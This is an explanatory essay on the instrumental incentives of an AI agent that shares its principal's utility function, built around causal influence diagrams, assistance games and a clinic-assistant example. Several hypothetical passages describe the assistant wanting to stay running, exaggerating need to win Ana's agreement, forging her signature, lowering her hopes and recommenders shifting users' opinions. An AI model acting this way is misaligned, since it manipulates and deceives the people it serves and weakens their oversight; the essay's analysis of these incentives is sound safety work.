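# Instrumental incentives of an AI agent that shares its principal's utility function

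## What it means for an agent and its principal to share a utility function

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An AI agent shares the utility function of its principal, the person or group it acts for, when it maximises the same function that measures how good outcomes are for the principal. Most worries about powerful AI concern agents whose goals conflict with those of the people they work for. An agent that shares its principal's utility function has no such conflict, but it can still have instrumental incentives, which are reasons to bring something about for its further effects.

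Suppose Ana runs a vaccination clinic, and an AI assistant orders her doses and books her appointments. Ana wants to vaccinate as many people as she can, and the assistant wants exactly the same thing. It therefore also wants a larger budget to buy doses. It wants to keep running, since nobody orders doses while it is off, and it wants Ana to agree with its plans, because her doubts delay the orders. It values the money, the running time and her agreement only because they lead to more vaccinations.

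### Utility, expected utility and policy

An agent rarely knows which outcome an act will have, so it needs a way to compare gambles. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, uses the example of choosing whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella in hand 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take it.

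If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. To share its principal's utility function, an assistant must therefore match the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities as well as her ranking of outcomes. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, changes no decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares this freedom to rescale to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

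An agent and its principal can share a utility function but assign different probabilities to outcomes. Suppose the assistant has the walker's original utilities but puts the chance of rain at 0.4. It then calculates an expected utility of 6 for leaving the umbrella and 5 for taking it. The two parties want the same thing but disagree about what to do, and each expects to gain, according to their shared utility function, from changing the other's mind.

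A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe before acting, such as "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain". A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

An agent can share its principal's utility function without wanting things for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot could learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but that nobody wants the robot to want coffee as a result. A robot that shares the human's utility function assigns high utility to the human having coffee, as the human does.

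The coffee is an end, something with value "for its own sake", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* puts it. Filling the kettle is a means. A means has value because of what it causes, and it loses that value if it turns out not to have that effect. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) gives the example of a headache pill. Its utility depends on whether one has a headache, but only as long as one believes that the pill relieves headaches. Vassend concludes that probability flows downstream, from causes to effects, while value flows upstream, from effects to causes. Working out which means an agent has reason to care about therefore requires knowing what causes what.

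### Drawing the assistant's problem

A causal influence diagram is such a map, a graph without loops whose nodes are decisions, utilities, and chance variables for everything else. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw decisions as squares and utilities as diamonds. Most arrows represent causal influence. An arrow into a decision, drawn as a dotted line, is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. The agent can base its choice only on the variables it observes this way. Leaving out an arrow also makes an assumption, that there is no direct influence.

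In the diagram for Ana's clinic, a chance node *N* on the left represents the number of people who will come this month. A square *D* represents the assistant's decision whether to ask for more money. A dotted arrow runs from *N* to *D* because the assistant sees the appointment requests before deciding. An arrow runs from *D* to a chance node *B*, the number of doses Ana pays for. A diamond *U* on the right represents the number of people vaccinated and has arrows from *N*, *B* and *D*.

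This drawing shows which influences exist but gives no sizes. To calculate anything, one needs a structural causal influence model, a framework that Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced. In the definition that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give, it has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram;
- a background variable for each node, standing for whatever the diagram leaves out;
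- a function for each node except the decision, which computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and from its background variable;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy. The policy then fills the gap, and every variable in the model has a definite probability distribution. Invented numbers for the clinic might look like this:

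| Variable | Kind | How it takes its value |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, people who will come | chance | 60 or 100, each with probability 0.5 |
| *D*, ask for more money | decision | 1 for asking, 0 for not asking |
| *B*, doses Ana pays for | chance | 100 if the assistant asks and Ana agrees (probability 0.8), otherwise 60 |
| *U*, people vaccinated | utility | the smaller of *N* and *B*, minus 5 if the assistant asks |

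In a busy month, asking yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 87 vaccinations on average, and not asking yields 60. The 5 accounts for time the assistant spends making the case instead of booking. In a quiet month, asking yields 55 and not asking yields 60. The optimal policy is to ask only in busy months, which yields an average of 73.5 vaccinations a month.

We use interventions to express "what if?" questions. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for the variable *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the other functions unchanged. A potential response is the value a variable would take under an intervention. The subscript in $B_0$ stands for do(*D* = 0), so $B_0$ is the number of doses Ana would have paid for if the assistant had not asked, which is 60.

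Potential responses can also be nested. $U_{B_0}$ is the number of people who would be vaccinated if the assistant asked, as its policy requires, but Ana's budget stayed at what it would have been without the request. In a busy month this is 60 − 5 = 55. The difference between 55 and the expected 87, which is 32 vaccinations, is the part of the assistant's influence that goes through the budget. Everitt, Carey and colleagues say there is an instrumental control incentive when such a difference exists under every optimal policy.

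The same model also gives values for the other two things the assistant wants. A guaranteed yes from Ana would raise vaccinations in a busy month from 87 to 95. If the assistant were off, nobody would ask, and the monthly average would drop from 73.5 to 60. Ana has the same utility function, so she gains as much as the assistant does from a guaranteed yes and from the assistant staying on.

This assumes that the diagram is right, but it could mislead in two ways. First, it might leave out an effect. Vassend requires a diagram to include every common effect of two of its variables, and gives the example of orange juice and a medicine that are harmless separately but cause a nasty side effect together. A larger vaccine order and a failing refrigerator could be such a pair. Second, the diagram might treat Ana as a chance node, with a fixed probability of saying yes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues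 warn in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that an analysis with a single decision-maker holds everyone else's policies constant, although people adapt. Ana may become harder to persuade once she notices how often the assistant asks. Representing her properly requires making her a second player, and then it matters what each player knows about the utility function they share.

### Three senses of sharing

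In the simplest case, both parties know the function. Ana and the assistant both know that their shared function counts vaccinations. They can still differ in their beliefs and abilities, as in the umbrella example.

Sharing a utility function makes the case simple because it removes the usual source of trouble between principals and agents. In the economists' principal–agent problem, an employer designs incentives for an employee with his own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that in AI the misalignment arises entirely from missing information, because if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine. That is plausible for a planning program that takes an explicit reward function as input, but less clear for systems that acquire their dispositions through training.

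In the second sense the function is the same for both, but only the principal knows its parameters. Ana may care more about vaccinating small children than healthy adults, and the assistant may not know by how much. This is an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Their definition has these parts:

- a set of world states;
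- a set of actions for the human, and another for the robot;
- a probability distribution for the next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function *R* that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a probability distribution from which the initial state and θ come;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

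The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At each step, the human and the robot see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. An optimal policy pair is a human policy and a robot policy that together maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. A best response is a weaker notion, since it only has to do as well as possible given one particular policy of the other player.

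An example from the same paper shows how a robot that doesn't know θ can make a worse choice for the human. A human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If its best estimate of θ is 0.5, it should make 50 of each, for an expected value of 50, compared with 45 for either of the other options. If θ is actually 0.8, the mixed batch is still worth 50, but 90 paperclips would have been worth 72. The human ends up with 22 units less than she could have had, even though the robot shares her utility function.

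The parameters can represent things other than weights on goods. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in a programming task they could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. In the paper's experiments, which use the building game Minecraft, θ is the plan of a house, one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans.

Versions of the game differ in what the players see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), both players have private and incomplete observations of the world, so the assistant may know things the human does not. In the original game, the robot never sees the rewards it earns. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the two play many rounds and the assistant sees the reward of each one, but because it does not know θ, it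 cannot work out what another action would have earned.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that the robot's belief after a human action also depends on the human's whole policy, because the robot has to consider how she would have acted with other goals. An order for 20 children's doses is strong evidence about Ana's priorities if she places it only when children come first, but almost no evidence if she places it every Monday out of habit.

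All these games assume that the principal has a utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that a single numerical utility requires complete preferences, meaning that the principal can rank any two outcomes or judge them equally good. A principal who finds two outcomes incomparable has no such function for an agent to share.

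In the third sense, the function depends on preferences that the agent can change. An assistance game keeps θ fixed, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) lets it vary. In the paper's model, each action of the AI affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, which stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. In a diagram, this adds an arrow from the agent's decision to the principal's preferences. In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request of hers for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order fast food. An instruction to maximise Alice's utility is ambiguous here because her earlier and later utility functions recommend different actions. The same ambiguity could arise for Ana if, after a year of reports about vaccination counts, she stopped caring about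 anything else in her clinic.

### A stipulation

All three senses assume that the agent and its principal share a utility function. This assumption rules out conflicting goals, so any remaining incentive must have another source. Nobody has shown that a current AI system satisfies the assumption.

Common training methods do not directly aim to give an agent its principal's utility function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns to produce answers that human raters prefer, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful ones. According to the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the reward in an assistance game depends directly on the human's preferences, whereas in reward modelling, where the agent learns a model of the reward from feedback, it depends on them through the feedback data. An agent that perfectly maximised such a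 learned reward would share its principal's utility function only as far as the feedback was accurate.

It is also an open question whether a trained system has a utility function in any strong sense. Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because many systems receive no reward after training. They care about whether treating the system as a maximiser predicts its behaviour well.

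Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested a prediction of this sort on seven language models. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility ranking to the choices. The rankings were coherent and predicted, on average, 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model's entry won. If the rankings worked as motives, the models should have produced better work for high-ranked outcomes than for low-ranked ones. Judges who did not know which outcome each entry was written for preferred the entry for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

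The models could do better work when prompted to, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt explicitly appealed for effort. Their work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences altogether. The experiment covers four writing tasks, and the seven models, which include DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, are not the strongest now in use, so it does not rule out that other systems pursue goals consistently. But it counts against inferring from a model's orderly choices that it maximises the same function in the rest of its work. An agent that shared its principal's utility function would have to maximise that function in every decision.

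## Why a shared utility function leaves control incentives in place

In the clinic model, asking for money in a busy month raises vaccinations through its effect on Ana's budget, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the budget. Under the general definition, it would have this incentive whether or not Ana shared its utility function.

Everitt and colleagues state the definition as a formula. Let *o* stand for whatever the agent observes before deciding. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some possible *o* and some alternative decision *d* give

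$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of following the policy. On the left, *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*, while everything else responds to what the policy actually chose. Carey and colleagues had defined the same notion in 2020 and called it a "control incentive". They point out that the difference between the two sides is known in causal inference as a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through one chosen intermediate variable.

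Suppose Ana's assistant can spend an afternoon raising donations for the clinic. Let *D* be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and let *X* be the donations, with *X* = *D*. The donations add 4 to Ana's utility and the lost afternoon subtracts 1, so the utility function she shares with the assistant is *U* = 4*X* − *D*. Raising the money gives a utility of 3 and not raising it gives 0, so the only optimal policy is to raise it. If the assistant followed this policy but the donations were held at the value they would have under *D* = 0, the afternoon would still be lost and no money would come in, so utility would be 4 × 0 − 1 = −1. Since −1 differs from 3, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the donations.

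The formula requires only that the two utilities differ, in either direction, so the notion is broader than its name suggests. If spending the afternoon on fundraising reduced utility by 5 instead of 1, the assistant would do best not to fundraise, for a utility of 0. With the donations set to what fundraising would have brought in, utility would be 4. These utilities differ, so the incentive exists even though the optimal policy is to do nothing about the donations. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the agent's influence on a variable is relevant to its choice. Whether the agent will use that influence depends on how much utility it would lose by doing so.

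### Reading incentives off a diagram

People often know which variables affect which others without knowing by how much. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. In the donations example, the path is *D* → *X* → *U*.

The proof has two cases. If no path runs from the decision through *X* to utility, then either the decision cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect utility. Replacing *X* with the value it would have had under another decision therefore leaves utility unchanged, whatever numbers the model uses. If there is such a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. For example, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path equal the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Utility then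 equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, and holding *X* at its value under the choice of 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0.

In the theorem, a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it, though other models with the same diagram may not. In the diagram of Ana's clinic, a path leads from the assistant's request through her budget to vaccinations. But if only 60 people came every month and Ana always paid for at least 60 doses, a larger budget would not lead to more vaccinations, and the assistant would have no control incentive on the budget.

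The graphical criterion is therefore better at ruling out incentives than at finding them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that nobody has established how often a model actually has an incentive that its diagram allows. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, since that depends on the sizes of the effects.

Even a correct finding that an incentive is absent can mislead when two variables move together. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive on one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive on its proxy. Suppose that flattery makes Ana both fonder of the assistant and quicker to sign orders, and that only the signatures affect vaccinations. The assistant has no control incentive on her fondness, but it may still flatter her to get her signatures.

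### Control the agent would like but cannot have

Before 2020, researchers used a different notion, the intervention incentive. An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could gain utility by choosing that variable's value. The amount it would gain is the variable's value of control.

Carey and colleagues object that the notion of an intervention incentive includes things the agent cannot bring about. A chess player would always gain from being able to make the opponent resign at once, so the player always has an intervention incentive on the resignation, even with no means of causing it. This incentive does not help explain the player's moves. The graphical criterion for an intervention incentive requires a path from the variable to utility that remains after one deletes the observations that are of no use to the agent, but it does not require a path from the decision to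 the variable.

In Carey's example, a player guesses how a fair coin has landed without seeing it, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The player's best expected utility is 0.5. A player who could also place the coin heads up would get 1, so the value of control is 0.5. But the player has no instrumental control incentive on the coin, because guessing does not affect how it landed.

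The two notions also give different amounts when both apply. In the donations example, free control of *X* would let the assistant have the money without spending the afternoon on fundraising. This would raise its utility from 3 to 4, so the value of control is 1. Losing its existing influence on the donations would lower its utility from 3 to −1, so fundraising contributes 4 to the plan the assistant actually follows.

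### Why sharing the function does not help

Suppose the assistant were instead a self-interested agent that gets 2 from the donations, perhaps because it keeps some of the money, and bears the same cost. Its utility is 2*X* − *D*. It gets 1 from raising the money, but would get −1 from the same action if the donations were held at 0. It therefore has a control incentive on the donations, as does the agent that shares Ana's utility function.

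The general argument runs as follows:

1. The agent follows a policy that maximises the expected value of a function *U*.
2. *U* is also the principal's utility function.
3. Under every optimal policy, the agent's decision affects the expected value of *U* by way of *X*.
4. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* whenever its decision affects, in this way, the expected value of the function it maximises.
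5. Therefore the agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*.

The definition of a control incentive does not depend on whether anyone else has the agent's utility function *U*, so sharing *U* cannot by itself remove an incentive.

Sharing a utility function can still change which variables the agent has an incentive to control. An assistant that cared about a commission on each booking would have an incentive to control its commission. If it took on Ana's utility function instead, and Ana did not care about commissions, that incentive would disappear. The assistant would then have an incentive to control everything it can influence that affects vaccinations, whether or not it had that incentive before.

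This matters most for means that serve many different ends. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed that advanced AI systems would try to survive and to obtain computing power, whatever their final goals. Carey treats both tendencies as undesired instrumental control incentives. If a means helps with almost any goal, it will usually help with the principal's goal too, so an agent that adopts her goal still has a reason to pursue it. Adopting her goal can even strengthen the incentive. In the donations example, losing influence over the money lowers the self-interested agent's utility by 2, but lowers the utility of the agent with Ana's utility function by 4.

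For present systems, the most doubtful premise is that the agent maximises anything. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the language models were not motivated by their rankings of outcomes. Such a system may not act on the incentives in its task. It would be odd to find this reassuring, however, since a system that ignores the means to its principal's ends is also a poor assistant.

### The objection that this is only usefulness

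One could reply that an assistant should have such incentives. Ana uses her assistant to influence the doses, the bookings and the budget for the sake of vaccinations. In *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2025) similarly argues that instrumental tendencies result from how such systems are constituted and are not accidental malfunctions, and concludes that people should put less effort into eliminating them and more into understanding, managing and directing them.

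The formula supports a strong version of this reply. If *X* is utility itself, the left-hand side becomes the expected utility of making the alternative decision *d*. If that never differed from the right-hand side, all decisions would be equally good. An agent with no instrumental control incentive on anything, including utility, would therefore be useless, because its choices would make no difference to how well things go.

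So the aim cannot be to remove every control incentive, but the remaining ones are not necessarily benign. Ana's assistant could get a larger budget by showing her the appointment book or by forging her signature. In both cases, the decision affects the budget and the budget affects vaccinations, so the diagram is the same and the formula gives an incentive on the budget. Managing instrumental goals, as Fourie recommends, therefore requires another way to separate acceptable means from unacceptable ones.

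### When a shared utility makes a means harmless

A means is harmless to the principal if she would have no reason to object to it once she knew all about it. A shared utility function gives her some protection, because the agent adopts a means only if it expects her to gain by her own standard. Three conditions together turn that expectation into a reason for confidence:

- the agent's beliefs are accurate;
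- the principal reasons soundly;
- their utility function does not depend on something in the principal that the agent can alter.

An agent with exactly its principal's utility function can still harm the principal while trying to help if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks the donations are worth 4, but they are worth only 0.5 because the clinic's refrigerator is broken and most of the extra vaccine will spoil. The assistant raises the money expecting a utility of 3, but the result for Ana is −0.5. If the assistant had done nothing, the result would have been 0.

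Carey's distinction between incentives and intent is useful in such cases. An agent's instrumental control incentives depend on the real decision problem, while its intentions depend on what it believes the problem to be. One test of intent, which Carey takes from earlier work, asks whether some worse policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one if the variable were guaranteed to take the value it has under the chosen policy. The assistant believes that doing nothing is worth 0, but that it would be worth 4 if the donations arrived anyway, which is more than the 3 it expects from raising them. By this test, it intends to bring the donations about. Someone who knew only the true values would correctly conclude that the optimal policy is to leave the money alone, but would wrongly predict that the assistant will do so.

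The second condition, sound reasoning by the principal, removes the agent's reason to work around her. Suppose exaggerating the need for money in the clinic's busy months would raise the probability that Ana agrees from 0.8 to 0.95. The average would rise from 87 vaccinations to 93, so the assistant gains by exaggerating. If Ana instead weighed the evidence correctly, she would agree to every honest request made in a busy month, because she wants the vaccinations as much as the assistant does. The average would then be 95 with honest requests, and exaggerating could not raise it.

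Whether the exaggeration harms Ana is debatable, since she is 6 vaccinations better off by the utility function she shares with the assistant. But her agreement is no longer a check on the assistant. If the assistant has miscounted the appointments, the exaggeration hides a mistake that she might have noticed in an honest request. Poor reasoning by the principal is therefore most dangerous when the agent also has false beliefs.

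The third condition concerns what the utility function measures. Suppose Ana and the assistant both maximise her satisfaction with the month, which equals the number of people vaccinated minus the number she had hoped for. With the same effort, the assistant can either vaccinate 5 more people or persuade her to hope for 20 fewer. Lowering her hopes adds 20 to their shared utility and vaccinating more people adds only 5, so the optimal assistant lowers her hopes. This holds even if its beliefs are perfectly accurate and Ana reasons well about everything it tells her.

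Everitt and colleagues analyse a commercial case with this structure, in which a system recommends posts and receives utility for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect which posts the user clicks on. This path from decision to opinions to utility admits an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest that the system might act on this incentive because a more emotional user may be easier to predict, and so easier to supply with posts that attract clicks. The recommender does not share the user's utility function, so this is not a direct example of the problem, but it shows that a system can influence a user's opinions without planning to persuade them of anything in particular.

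A path-specific objective can remove the agent's incentive to influence the user's opinions by leaving out effects that travel through those opinions. In Carey's version, the recommender gets utility from the clicks the user would have made if its posts had not influenced their opinions. It still has a control incentive on those hypothetical clicks, so it has a reason to offer posts the user likes.

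All three conditions protect only the principal. If Ana does not mind taking donors from a neighbouring clinic, an assistant with her utility function will not either.

### Side effects and impact incentives

The neighbouring clinic's loss would be a side effect of the fundraising, since the loss does nothing to help Ana. Let *Y* = *D* be that loss, and keep *U* = 4*X* − *D*. No path leads from *Y* to utility, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on *Y*. Yet every optimal policy raises the money and so causes the loss.

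Carey introduced a broader notion, the impact incentive, to cover such cases. Given a baseline policy, a measure of distance between a variable's values, and a threshold, an agent has an impact incentive on the variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected distance from its value under the baseline exceeds the threshold. If the baseline is doing nothing, the neighbouring clinic's loss is 0 under the baseline and 1 under the optimal policy. The distance is therefore 1, and the assistant has an impact incentive on *Y* for any threshold below 1.

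The graphical criterion is weaker than the one for control incentives. The decision must have directed paths to both the variable and utility, but these paths can be separate. A recommender could therefore change its users' opinions without gaining anything from the change. Carey's example is persuasive videos that users would have preferred to click on even before their preferences changed.

Suppose Ana does care about her neighbours, and the shared utility function becomes 4*X* − *D* − *Y*. Raising the money then gives a utility of 2, but would give 3 if *Y* were held at 0. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the neighbours' loss, even though it would prefer not to cause any. Carey notes the same consequence for impact measures, which are penalties that designers add to an agent's objective to keep a variable near its baseline. The penalty gives the agent a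 reason to control that variable. If the variable is a person's political opinions, the agent could actively work against other influences on that person.

Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on how one draws the agent. Carey discusses a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each available action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the program is drawn as an agent that seeks reward, a path runs from its decision through the future state of the world to its utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that state. If the agent is drawn as only the part of the program that picks the highest estimate, the future state is no longer on the path to utility and the control incentive disappears, although the program and its effects are physically the same. In this second diagram, there can still be an impact incentive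 on the future state, and any harm to that state may still be finely tuned to the program's reward.

### More than one decision

Everitt and colleagues define instrumental control incentives only for problems with a single decision. With several decisions, whether one of them carries an incentive can depend on how the agent makes the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens only when two dials both show 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, its second decision carries a control incentive on the second dial. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows, so the second decision carries no such incentive.

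Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, in which it must hold under all optimal policies for the other decisions, at least one optimal policy, all policies, or at least one policy. In the lock example, the incentive on the second dial holds under all optimal policies but not under all policies. The single-decision criterion can still rule out all four versions. They are absent if redrawing the other decisions as chance variables leaves no path from the remaining decision through *X* to utility.

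This method has a gap when the principal makes some of the decisions. Suppose that Ana sets the first dial and the assistant sets the second. Treating her decision as a chance variable allows her to behave in any way, including ways that no sensible person with her utility function would choose. Carey points out that assuming that everyone plays sensibly could rule out incentives that the single-agent criterion admits. It could also reveal new ones. If one player can observe the other's policy and adapt to it, the two can influence each other along paths that the original diagram does not contain.

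## Learning what the principal wants

In the donations example, the assistant knew how much the money was worth to Ana. An assistant that doesn't know what its principal wants can gain by finding out, and sometimes it can also gain by changing what she wants.

Suppose the assistant books Ana's holidays too. As far as it knows, she is equally likely to prefer the seaside or the mountains. A booking that matches her preference is worth 10 to both of them, and any other booking is worth 0. The assistant would get 5 on average by guessing and 10 if it knew her preference before booking, so the value of information about her preference is 5.

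### Which facts are worth knowing

The value of information of a variable is the gain in expected utility from observing it before deciding. Everitt and colleagues find it by adding an information link from the variable to the decision and comparing the best achievable expected utility with and without the link. The variable must not be an effect of the decision, since nobody can observe the result of a choice before making it.

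A fact can be informative but have no value of information to an agent that can already work it out from what it observes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right number depends on her physical activity, which the program cannot observe, but it does have the step count from her fitness tracker. An estimate of her walking distance, calculated from the step count alone, is also informative about her activity, but it adds nothing if the program already has the step count.

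The test for this on a diagram is d-separation. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction unless something blocks it. Observing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path, as observing the step count does here, and so does observing a common cause. Where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, that variable blocks the path until someone observes it or one of its effects. For example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The two are independent, but once the alarm has sounded, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

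A diagram with one decision admits value of information for a variable if and only if the variable is d-connected to at least one utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

### Response incentives

Some facts are worth knowing but out of reach. Carey and colleagues mention a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The altitude still has value of information, but it cannot influence what the pilot does. To describe the facts that do shape an agent's choices, they introduced the response incentive. An agent has one on a variable *X* if every optimal policy reacts to changes in *X*. Formally, for every optimal policy there is some intervention do(*X* = *x*) and some setting ε of the background variables for which

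$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

so that the agent decides differently when *X* is changed.

The graphical criterion starts by deleting the information link from every observation that is useless given the others, such as the estimate of walking distance. The diagram admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path from *X* to the decision remains.

In the holiday example, let *P* be Ana's preference, *A* her answer when the assistant asks, and *D* the booking. The arrows run *P* → *A* → *D*, and both *P* and *D* affect utility. The answer is useful because *P* affects both it and utility, so the link *A* → *D* stays. The path from *P* to *D* therefore remains, and the assistant has a response incentive on Ana's preference. This is desirable because a good assistant makes a different booking when she wants a different holiday.

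Other response incentives are less welcome. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. Race affects which school a student attends, but it affects grades only through the school. Adding race to the prediction would therefore not improve it, so race has no value of information. Every optimal prediction still responds to race, because race affects the school.

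### Asking, watching and waiting

Suppose that asking Ana reduces utility by 1, because it interrupts her, and that she answers correctly. Asking then yields 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 5 for guessing. If her answer were right only with probability *q*, asking would yield 10*q* − 1, which is better than guessing when *q* is above 0.6.

The assistant may also learn what Ana wants by observation. If the shoes in her hall indicate her preference correctly 80 per cent of the time, booking by the shoes yields 8, so it is still worth asking her. Asking would stop being worthwhile if the shoes were right more than 90 per cent of the time. An assistant that overestimates how reliable such clues are will stop asking too early, even though it wants exactly what Ana wants. Some ways of observing her are also manipulative. For example, the assistant might learn more about her tastes by hiding the hotel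 prices and seeing what she picks.

Waiting is a third possibility. If Ana will announce her choice next week anyway, and the delay lowers the payoff by 2, waiting yields 8. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats this kind of problem as a delayed specification assistance game, in which the agent learns the true reward function at a certain time and nothing about it before then. Until then, the agent does best by trading off expected reward against its ability to do well under many possible reward functions. Making a refundable booking is a simple way to keep that ability.

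Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in an assistance game the common reward already gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to reward the robot separately for learning. In their office-supplies example, the human first makes two items while the robot watches. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely and that the true value is 0.52. If the human ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one paperclip and one staple instead, they are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, and the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

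A robot that assumes people act as if it weren't there can miss what they try to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a case where a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for shape A, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good. Let *b* be the robot's initial probability that she wants A. If the robot reads her moves literally, a block at the side raises this probability to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Starting from 0.3, it reaches only 0.46, so the robot goes on to build B. A block on top would be evidence for B, so neither move can stop the robot from building B.

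A robot that expects her to choose informative moves infers instead that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion. Earlier researchers doubted that robots should assume this, because people do not always act to inform. The paper replies that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. This is an advantage over a robot that nothing can redirect, but a responsive robot can also overreact to a careless move.

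### Learning a goal in Minecraft

Researchers could solve assistance games with only about ten possible goals until Laidlaw and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in Minecraft. In it, a human and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human sees the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

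The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. An assistant trained this way would have earned more reward by learning the plan, but most of its early actions were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted its rewards and training, it built only 7 per cent of the house.

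The AssistanceZero algorithm separates learning the goal from acting on it. It trains a neural network to predict the house plan and the human's next actions, choose moves, and estimate their long-run value. A search procedure then uses these predictions to plan ahead. Working with a simulated human on houses it had not seen in training, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house. The simulated human placed or removed 158 blocks, down from 200 when working alone, and the pair completed 80 per cent of the house, up from 71 per cent.

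The team also tested the assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average. They rated an assistant trained to imitate a human expert 1.7, and the expert 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the first assistant learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

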